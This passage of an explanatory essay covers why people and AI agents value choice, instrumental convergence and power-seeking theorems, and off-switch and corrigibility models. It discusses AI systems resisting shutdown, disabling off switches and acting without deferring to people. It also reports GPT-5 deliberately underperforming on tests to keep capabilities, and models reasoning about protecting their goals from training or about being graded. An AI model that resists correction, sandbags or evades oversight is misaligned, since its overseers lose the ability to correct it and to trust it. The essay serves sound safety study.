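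An animal that worked out the best choice in every place would gain an average of 1.35 units of energy more than one that always went to the single tree. An animal that simply preferred having two trees would gain 1.25 more. If working out the best choice uses more than 0.1 units, the animal with the simple preference will do better. But an experimenter who tested that animal only in the tenth place would see it give up energy for a choice that brought no benefit.

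The experiments partly fit this account. People pay for choice when it has no value, but it influences them less as the alternative improves, so their liking for choice adds to their other reasons without overriding them. The rule can't be a fixed bonus for having a choice, though, because doubling the stakes in Bartling and colleagues' game roughly doubled the value people placed on control. A bonus proportional to the stakes would fit better, and it would also have served the animal well, since a spare tree is worth more when the fruit is more nourishing.

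A liking for choice might instead have evolved because it helps animals learn. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that an animal that gets food through its own actions knows what to do next time, unlike one that is simply given food. Their participants still wanted to choose when there was nothing to learn, which is consistent with this origin because a liking that evolved to help animals learn could persist in tasks where it doesn't.

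The liking for choice may instead have evolved as a defence against domination. In a species that lives in groups, an animal that lets others decide may get the worst of the food, and giving way once may encourage others to demand more. This would explain why people pay more to avoid a stranger's choice than to avoid a coin toss. But it doesn't explain why they also pay to avoid the coin toss, or to choose for themselves rather than let a computer program choose. It also seems to predict that people will value control most when others' interests conflict with their own, but Bartling and colleagues found that principals valued control more when the agent's interests were closer to theirs.

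People could also learn to like choice during their own lives. If choosing usually leads to better results, they may come to enjoy it, as they do the sound of a dinner bell. *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* (Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi, 2017) reports some evidence for this from a video game in which players pressed a key rapidly to charge a weapon. Being able to choose between weapons that took similar effort to charge did little to motivate players, but it motivated them more when the game also included choices that affected how hard they had to work.

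The large differences between countries also suggest that experience matters. They don't rule out an inherited liking for choice, because experience could shape it, just as people everywhere get hungry but learn to like different foods.

Experiments with animals could help to separate these explanations. If researchers raised animals in an environment where having a choice never led to a better result, an inherited preference for choice should still develop, but a learned one shouldn't. Comparing closely related species would then help to show why an inherited preference evolved. If it is a simple substitute for calculating option value, it should be stronger in species whose food supply is less reliable. If it is a defence against domination, it should be stronger in species with strict hierarchies and appear mainly when another animal would make the decision.

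### What the liking evolved for and what it aims at

Even if people evolved to like choice because options were useful, they needn't want it for that reason. People like sweet things because sugar was a good source of energy for their ancestors, but someone who puts calorie-free sweetener in her coffee wants the taste and hasn't miscalculated the calories. Similarly, a person may want to choose for herself even if she knows that it won't improve the result.

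Someone who pays to choose may also want something that comes with choosing, such as pride. Stolz, Müller-Pinzler and colleagues (2020), in *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics*, compared a task where people picked one of two colours with one where they looked for the brightest of several squares. The chance of winning was secretly 50% in both. People felt prouder of winning when they thought it depended on their skill, and this pride predicted how willing they were to give up money to play the skill task. They may also have expected to win the skill task more often, so they could have given up some of the money because they mistakenly thought their odds were better. If people pay for pride, they should pay less for choices they know depend only on luck.

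Showing people how much they lose on average by keeping control is the most direct way to find out why they keep it. Suppose a participant in the shapes experiment sees that her picks are no better than chance and that keeping control costs her an average of £2 a round. She should now start to delegate if she had been relying on a rule of thumb to earn more money, but she may decide that keeping control is worth £2 if she wants to choose for its own sake.

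Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' participants seemed partly aware of what they were losing, which suggests that at least some of them wanted control for its own sake. But they never learned that the shapes were random. An experimenter could tell participants this, check that they believed it, and measure how much of the premium remained.

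## Would agents with almost any goal keep their options open?

An agent can keep its options open because they help it get what it wants, even if it doesn't value choice itself. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that this is true of agents with almost any goal. A robot that fetches coffee and a robot that makes paperclips want different things, but both will fail if someone switches them off, and both could use more money and information. This claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

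The argument is about agents that calculate what would help them reach their goals, so it doesn't depend on AI systems resembling people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that power would be useful to an AI system even if the system lacked the desire for power that evolution may have given people.

### Two doors

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In each state of their model, an agent chooses an action, which determines either the next state or the probability of reaching each of several states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much discounted reward as possible.

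Imagine an agent facing two doors. The left door leads to a single end state that the agent can never leave, such as being switched off. The right door leads to a hall with n exits, each to a different end state. The agent can't stay in the hall or come back.

Turner and colleagues describe a plan by how often it takes the agent to each state, with later visits counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, an agent that takes the left door stays in the end state forever, which counts as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9 visits. An agent that takes the right door gets 0.9 of a visit to the hall and 8.1 visits to the end state it chooses. To find a plan's value, they multiply each state's discounted visits by its reward and add up the results.

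For a very patient agent, with γ close to 1, the brief stop in the hall hardly matters, so the agent should go to the best end state. Suppose an observer doesn't know the rewards and treats them as independent draws from one distribution, with no ties. Each of the n + 1 end states is then equally likely to be the best, and n of them are reached through the hall. The hall is the better choice with probability n/(n + 1), which is 75% with three exits and 99% with 99 exits.

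Impatience weakens the effect. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability is (1 − γ)/2 + γn/(n + 1). With three exits, this is 72.5% when γ is 0.9. It falls to 50% when γ is 0, because the agent then compares only the rewards of the left end state and the hall.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

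Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per period. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single end state has a power of ½, the average of one reward, and the hall with three exits has a power of ¾, the average of the highest of three rewards.

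A patient agent loses little power by taking a step it can immediately undo. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' power differs by at most 1 − γ, which is close to 0 for a patient agent. As with the dam, a large loss requires a step that is hard to undo.

### What "most goals" means

The figure n/(n + 1) depends on how the observer assumes rewards are distributed. Turner and colleagues avoid this assumption by taking any reward function and shuffling its numbers among the states in every possible way. They compare how many of the shuffled versions favor each choice.

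*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or stay alive and finish with either an apple or a cherry. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth 10 in only two of the six possible orders, so staying alive is best in the other four.

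Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power. They count one state as having at least as many options as another if its possible plans include a relabelled copy of the other's plans. For example, a hall with three exits contains a copy of a hall with two. For any reward function, at least as many shuffled versions give the three-exit hall more power as give it less. They also prove that entering the region with more options tends to be optimal, as long as the agent has no other way into either region.

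Exact copies are rare. In the two-door example, the agent reaches the left end state one step sooner than it could reach any of the others, so the plans don't quite match. This difference doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues show that such agents tend not to end up in any particular end state if others are available. If shutdown is one of several end states, avoiding it is therefore best under most reward functions.

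The more powerful state is still not always the best choice. Power is an average over goals, so a few goals that gain a great deal from a state can outweigh many that lose a little. Turner and colleagues give an example where going to the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

An observer calculates an agent's power by finding the best choice for each possible goal and averaging the values of those choices. The planner who expects a survey makes a similar calculation, but averages over unknown facts about the valley. The agent knows its own goal throughout.

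To keep the arithmetic simple, each end state is now a single prize, and γ is 1. Suppose an agent values the left end state at 0.9 and the best of the three exits at 0.8. It loses nothing if someone locks the hall, so it should give up nothing to keep the hall open, even though an observer would have said there was a 75% chance it wanted to go there.

An agent that wants to enter the hall wants only one of its exits. If it values the exits at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 and the left end state at 0.5, it should give up as much as 0.3 to keep the hall open, but nothing to keep the two worse exits. As soon as it reaches the hall, it will leave by its favorite exit and permanently lose its other options.

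An agent that doesn't yet know its goal is in the planner's position. Suppose it will learn the value of each exit when it reaches the hall. It expects 0.5 from the left end state and 0.75 from the hall, so it should give up as much as 0.25 to keep the hall open. The whole 0.25 is quasi-option value, because without this information every end state would look equally good. The agent should also give up some value to keep extra exits. The third exit adds about 0.08, since the hall would be worth only 0.67 with two.

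The power of a state is therefore its value to an agent that will learn its goal on arrival. The table shows how differently the two types of agent respond to a penalty if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the hall has three exits.

| Price of keeping the hall open | Share that pay, if they know their goal | Share that pay, if they will learn it in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | All |
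| 0.2 | 55% | All |
| 0.3 | 45% | None |
| 0.5 | 27% | None |

None of these agents has an autonomy drive. An observer who assumed the hall was worth 0.25 to every agent would think that those giving up 0.5 for it had given up too much, though the hall is worth at least 0.5 to them. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal could check for a drive by first letting the agent reveal its favorite exit, then requiring it to give something up if it wants to keep the others.

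Agents are often uncertain even if their goals are fixed. A system designed only to make paperclips may not know which of three factories will make the most, so it has a reason to keep all three until it learns more. Its developers can also make it uncertain about the goal itself. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a game in which an AI doesn't know its objective until a person reveals it. The AI does best by maximising its expected performance over all the plausible objectives, which gives it a reason to avoid irreversible steps in the meantime.

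### How much follows from rationality alone?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a rational agent whose desires were drawn at random. He assumes that the agent is equally likely to value any outcome, and that how much it values one outcome is independent of how much it values the others. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either.

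A bias appears when choices come in sequence. Suppose the agent sees one prize a day for ten days and has to take one, which ends the game. There is only a 10% chance that it likes the first day's prize best, so it will probably wait. Of any two plans, each is still equally likely to be the better one, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. Gallow concludes that rationality favors choices that allow more choices later. He also finds a bias towards leaving less to chance and, in many decisions, towards preserving one's present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

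Gallow thinks these biases fall well short of what Bostrom needs. One reason is that a bias towards possible later choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Other things being equal, if the agent has random desires and picks a whole plan in advance, it will probably play at least once, because only one plan starts with the safe option and many start with roulette.

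Gallow also points out that pursuing something useful can be irrational. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't think the money is worth the time it would take to earn. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to collect resources. One choice can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

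In a reply to critics, Gallow said that the part of his argument to object to was how he spread probability over desires. This choice greatly affects the result. For example, if the agent likes all the exits from the hall equally, the chance that it prefers the hall is 50%, however many exits there are.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much an observer can predict while assuming very little about these probabilities. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from it. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other position's set of lotteries in every direction, almost any agent will choose it, and would give something up or take some risk to get there.

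This stronger result explains why an agent that knows its goal may still want money. Spare exits are useless to it, but money might raise its chance of reaching its favorite exit from 50% to 80%. Tarsney treats all-purpose resources such as money and computing power as an approximate case of this, since they can help with almost any goal. "Power" can therefore mean having more alternatives or being better able to get a particular one, and an agent that is sure what it wants has reason to give something up only for the second. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to free information, which an agent can always ignore.

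Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no general way exists to rank such choices by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to ½, leaving a ⅙ chance of each of the others.

| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
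|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome (worth 0; the others are worth 1) | 1 | 0.83 |
| To get one good outcome (worth 1; the others are worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An observer who doesn't know which sort of goal is more common can't predict the choice. The exception is a position from which the agent could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents would be tempted to seek such a position, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what agents will do in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for that much control.

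### Imperfect and trained agents

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to agents that always act optimally, which no real system does. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. For example, suppose we can match each setting of a decision procedure that makes Pac-Man die with n settings that keep him alive, without using any of those settings twice. Then at least n times as many settings keep him alive as make him die.

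This condition covers some very simple procedures. One of their examples is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another picks an outcome at random. If it were choosing an end state in our building, it would go through the three-exit hall 75% of the time, like the patient agents, although it has no goal. So an observer who sees an agent keep its options open can't conclude that it values them, or even that it has calculated anything.

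Training also gives a system some goals and rules out others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit a system's behaviour in training. In their example, a system was trained on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fit this training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and ran to the end.

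Shuffling the rewards for states that never came up in training doesn't change how a system would have behaved in training. Krakovna and Kramar use this to show that, if the system is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with that behavior favor avoiding shutdown in a new situation, where n is the number of states the system could reach and keep returning to. They assume that the system learns one of these goals at random and that the new situation leads to none of the states it saw in training. They also assume that no reward is negative, since otherwise shutdown could be a way to avoid further losses.

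In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to counting shuffled goals. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he couldn't easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options makes a crime the best choice in three-quarters of the shuffled versions instead of half, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, if training reliably makes a system willing to shut down, giving it a thousand more alternatives needn't make it any less willing.

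This is a strong objection to reading the theorems as forecasts. Krakovna and Kramar answer part of it by excluding goals that training would have corrected, but they still assume that the remaining goals are equally likely. Thorstad expects a capable system to carry its values over to new situations more sensibly than this assumption implies. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. But Turner points out in his dissertation that an AI can know what people want without being motivated to do it, and a good answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act when working alone on a long task.

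Thorstad's other challenge concerns which states to count. Suppose a developer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is best for most goals. In our building, replacing the left end state with 30 Dreamland states would raise the chance that a patient agent goes left from 25% to 91%.

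A sensible agent would presumably treat all the dreams as much the same, and the chance would go back to 25%. Thorstad agrees, but argues that anyone who gives this answer can no longer infer that agents will avoid shutdown merely from the fact that it is a single state. A defender could reply that staying active leads to outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals, while being switched off doesn't. This seems right for many goals, but it is a claim about what agents are likely to want, and the counting argument was supposed to work without such claims.

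### Keeping options and taking control

Even if most agents would avoid shutdown, it wouldn't follow that they would try to take control from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

Thorstad thinks the gap is large. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent would disempower humanity to keep its options open only if it valued those options more than everything it would destroy. The theorems can't show whether agents would value options that much, because they measure how many goals favor an option, not how strongly. An agent that goes through the right door because it slightly prefers one of the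 exits counts the same as one that would do anything to get there.

Removing people might not leave an agent with more options. Gallow points out that other agents create decisions, so a future without people might contain fewer choices. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so all of them have complete power over the order at the same time.

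But Tarsney adds that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. For example, a system can't guarantee that it stays on if a person can always use its off switch, so a system that wants to keep running has a reason to disable the switch. How much further it would go depends on what else it values, what it would lose by resisting and how much control it might gain.

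### Agents built to like options

Developers can also build an agent to seek options for their own sake. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent's actions can transmit to its own future situation. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach. An agent in a hall with eight exits has 3 bits of empowerment, and an agent stuck in a single end state has none.

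An agent that maximises empowerment would take the right door, like most of Turner and colleagues' patient agents. If agents could stay in the hall, one with an ordinary goal would usually still walk straight to its favourite exit, but the empowerment maximiser would stay forever, because every exit leads to a place with no further choices. Like Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, it ranks halls only by their number of exits.

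Suppose a developer gives a robot a task, plus a bonus of 0.1 for each bit of empowerment in the room it enters. The left door leads to an end state worth 0.9 for the task, with no bonus. The right door leads to a room with eight exits, the best of which is worth 0.7. Eight exits give three bits of empowerment, so the bonus is 0.3, and the robot takes the right door because 0.7 + 0.3 is more than 0.9. Judged by its task alone, it has given up 0.2 for options that were worth nothing to it.

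An agent can also try to raise or lower someone else's empowerment. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that minimised a person's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while agents that maximised it were helpful.

Turner's dissertation proposes a more cautious design, attainable utility preservation, for cases where developers may have specified the wrong reward. A factory robot with a badly written reward function might break expensive equipment, and correcting the function afterwards wouldn't repair the damage. The method therefore penalises the robot for changing its ability to do various other tasks. In Turner's experiments, this made agents more careful even when the other tasks were random.

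The robot's developers gave it a preference for keeping options open for the same reason that the planner waits for the survey. They expect to learn something, and they want the equipment to be intact when they correct the reward. The robot itself has no quasi-option value to protect, because it already has a goal and doesn't expect to learn a better one.

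## When would a calculating agent leave the choice to someone else?

Unlike the factory robot, a machine could be designed to account for the chance that it is wrong about what people want. If a person can judge the machine's plan better than it can, the machine can gain by letting her decide, much as the planner gains by waiting for the survey.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot with one plan and three possible moves. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce the plan and wait for a person to approve it or press the switch. The robot wants what is best for that person but isn't sure what that is, and she can't describe her preferences completely enough for anyone to program them in.

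### What a working off switch is worth to the machine

Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −3 to the person. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, she will approve the plan when it is worth 4 and press the switch when it is worth −3, for an average of 2. The robot should give up as much as 1.5 to keep its off switch working, which is the 0.5 probability of a bad plan times the loss of 3 that the switch prevents.

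Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot can't lose on average by deferring to a person who always judges correctly, and that it gains on average whenever its plan could be good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the planner's survey.

The robot benefits because the person's decision depends on what the plan is worth. If the robot instead faced a storm with a 50% chance of being struck by lightning, waiting for the storm to pass would be worth only 0.25, and the robot should act first. A robot that treated the person's decision as equally unrelated to the plan's value would have the same reason to disable its switch.

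But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 2 − 3.5e. This is better than acting as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%, so an unsure robot should defer even to a rather poor judge. A confident robot has much less to gain from deferring.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the error rate is below |
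|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 43% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 3.93 | 3.96 | 0.75% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | Never better |

If the robot is certain about what it should do, it gains nothing by deferring, and it loses if the person makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

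They also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's worth follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the person's chance of approving the plan rises with its worth, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of what she knows, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best move depends on only five statistics.

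If developers make a robot exaggerate its uncertainty about what people want, it ignores useful evidence and does less for those people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Deferring only when a refusal would be convincing

The robot's gain from deferring instead of acting equals the chance that the person refuses, times the loss it would then expect from the plan. With even odds and an error rate of e, a refusal is right with probability 1 − e, so the plan's expected value after a refusal is 4e − 3(1 − e). This is negative only if e is below 3/7, the same limit as before. The robot therefore defers only if a refusal would change its mind. If it would still favor the plan after she refused, which is when she most needs the switch, it prefers to act without asking.

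*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small rate of human error can make it better for an agent not to defer. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. As far as he knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything between −10 and 90 to her, so it is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflected what she wanted, asking first would be worth 40.5. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

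At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7 to Rob. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for himself would be worth 40, because he would book regardless of her answer. Free information still can't make him worse off, but deferring is worth about 0.3 less because it also requires him to give up the option of ignoring her.

Rob may also have reason to decline the information. The proof that free information can't hurt assumes that an agent maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a real AI system could at best approximate it. Suppose Rob is 90% sure of its plan and the person is a perfect judge, but there is a 10% chance that a fault in Rob's reasoning will make it do the opposite of what she says. Asking her then has an expected value of 3.21, compared with 3.3 for acting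 without asking. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that can't assign exact probabilities, may also turn down free information.

One reply is that Rob is right not to ask, since he has good evidence and Alice sometimes makes mistakes. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the design was attractive because developers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, and now they have to specify Rob's initial beliefs correctly instead.

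High stakes make a machine more likely to defer only if it recognises them. If the bad outcome in our example is −300 instead of −3, a robot that is 99% sure of its plan should still defer to someone who is wrong up to 43% of the time. Neth discusses a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that gave too little weight to how much people would mind might go ahead without asking.

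### When the goal contains an error

Developers might make a mistake that no answer from a person can correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with even odds. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system calculates the risky action's worth as 2 or 54. Both numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person says. In 5% of cases, the system has the error and the action is actually worth −50. The person's average loss from these cases is 2.5, more than she can hope to gain in all the others.

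Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey. If programmers hard-wire it to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut down any system that takes the risky one. This policy is worth 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the faulty system can find a route on which the command doesn't work.

Carey also considers giving the system, when it shuts down, exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected. This works if avoiding the command leaves the system slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small module that programmers can check thoroughly, rather than on a flawless account of everything people might want.

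The difficulty goes beyond programming errors. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends earlier results about shutdown resistance to cover reward-maximising agents that see only part of their situation.

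### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

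| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code can do little harm, but modern code might crash the computer, so the person's knowledge matters more there. The assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though they want the same thing and she makes no mistakes.

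The assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Garber and colleagues found a counterexample showing that telling her more does not always make the assistant defer more.

Their second example has three versions of the operating system and two types of code. When the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. When she knows the full number, it should run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other. She then knows which type any question is about, and because she also knows the exact version, she can block that code on the only version where it would do serious harm. This raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33. The assistant asks less often only because doing so makes better use of what each of them knows, though an observer might think it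 wanted more control.

### Looking after someone else's options

A machine that defers needs someone to tell it what to do. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could work without instructions, so they trained it to give another agent more choice. They measured choice by how many different situations that agent could reach within a set number of steps, or by how varied those situations were. The justification comes from Turner and colleagues' theorems. If more options help with most goals, a helper can be useful without knowing the other agent's goal.

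In one test, the other agent wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch. In another test, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it, and the helper did about as well as one that was rewarded for every apple. In a game of tag, helpers protected an agent from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the agent's own reward did. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the measure of choice gave constant feedback, while the reward changed only when someone caught the agent.

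But a helper that tries to increase another agent's choice can stop her from using it. When the apple was at the end of a dead-end passage, some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go. Looking further ahead and giving more weight to the future solved the problem in this test. Because these helpers value another agent's choice in itself, they can keep options open without regard to what the options are for, like the empowerment maximiser that never leaves the hall.

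Turner's attainable utility preservation, the method behind the factory robot's penalty, protects people's options less directly. If an agent can still do a range of other tasks, its developers can probably still get it to do what they really wanted. Turner found that the method also worked, without making the agent worse at its task, in a more complex environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die.

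### How much would a drive for control change?

The off-switch game can test whether an agent has a drive for autonomy. An agent that only calculates gives up control when another judge is better informed and shares its goal, while an agent with the drive may keep control even when it expects a worse result. Suppose one robot only calculates, and another does the same calculations but also assigns a value of 1 to being in control. The plan is again worth 4 or −3, with even odds.

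| Judge's error rate | Calculator | Robot with a drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pays up to 1.5 to hand over control | Pays up to 0.5 to hand over control |
| 1/7 | Pays up to 1 to hand over control | Indifferent |
| 2/7 | Pays up to 0.5 to hand over control | Pays up to 0.5 to keep control |
| 3/7 | Indifferent | Pays up to 1 to keep control |
| 1/2 | Pays up to 0.25 to keep control | Pays up to 1.25 to keep control |

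Both robots hand over control to a perfect judge and keep it when the judge is guessing, so the best way to tell them apart is to use a fairly good judge. At an error rate of 2/7, a robot that gives up 0.5 to keep control also misses the 0.5 it would have gained by deferring, which leaves it 1 worse off than if it had deferred. The people who chose between meaningless shapes took a similar loss to keep control.

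The experimenter has to make sure the agent believes the judge shares its goal. If the judge approves plans for reasons unrelated to that goal, its decisions are no better than a coin toss, and a calculating agent should keep control. The agent also mustn't know anything about the plan that the judge doesn't, or it might have a reason to act alone, as the assistant with the legacy code did.

Developers can also train a system to defer as a habit. It would then hand over control even to a judge who was guessing, and would give up too much to do so. If the system also had a drive for control, the two might cancel out and make it look like a calculating agent. The experimenter could detect this by changing who takes over. For example, a habit of obeying people shouldn't apply to a random device.

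### What is known about language models?

A test on language models would have to control for wording, among other things. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) described the same kinds of choices as gains or as losses. When the models had no further information, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording than with the gain wording.

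The gap was smaller in all six models when they could read two cards with information about the options. A change in the question's format may explain part of this, and most of the cards counted against the risky option. An experimenter who tells a model that it will "lose" an option might therefore be measuring its response to that word. Describing the same offer both ways would help to check this.

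Sensitivity to wording is different from a dislike of losses. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how they would feel about winning or losing various amounts. When they rated each outcome separately, they gave more weight to gains than to equal losses, the opposite of what people do. This difference largely disappeared when they chose between a gamble and a certain amount, and they showed little loss aversion.

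Shin and Ariely thought players in the door game kept clicking to avoid the pain of a loss. If they were right, and if these results carry over to games with disappearing options, language models should let doors close more readily than people do.

Long menus can also make a model's decisions worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models with as many as 640 options and found that they became less accurate as the number of options grew. Asking them to reason step by step or criticise their own answers sometimes helped, but accuracy still fell as the list grew. An experimenter who assumed that a model always picked the best option would therefore overestimate what an extra option was worth to it, and so underestimate any excess payment.

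### Models that reason about being changed

According to Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly in tests to stop developers from removing capabilities that would help it reach a long-term goal. The goals that testers gave it also strongly affected how deceptive it was. A calculating agent might also do badly on purpose to keep capabilities that were useful for its goal. To find out whether GPT-5 gave up more than the capabilities were worth, testers would have to vary both how useful they were and how much it had to give up to keep them.

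Two researchers at Apollo, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, were later reading records of ordinary behavioural tests when they noticed a model reasoning about its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced in training and make similar actions more likely later, even though the tests didn't mention training or future models. In deciding what to do, GLM-5.3 sometimes also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be.

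For an agent with a fixed goal, training that replaces the goal is irreversible, since the retrained agent won't want to change back. An agent that behaves well in training to avoid such a change keeps open the option of pursuing its present goal. A machine that deferred for the reasons in the off-switch game would instead treat retraining as useful evidence that it had been wrong.

GLM-5.3's reasoning doesn't fit neatly into either category. Højmark and Newman say the goals it was protecting seemed to be those its developers intended, but warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. Their best guess is that the habit came from reasoning about how to earn rewards during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. If so, the habit would be a learned form of calculation rather than a love of independence. The records show that the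 model can think about protecting its goals, but not what it would give up to avoid being changed.

Models that think about how they are being graded are also harder to test. OpenAI found that by the end of one stage of reinforcement learning, this reasoning was so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether a model thought it was in a test. A model might hand over control because it guesses that graders reward obedience, and behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading it.

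### Could a drive come from human writing?

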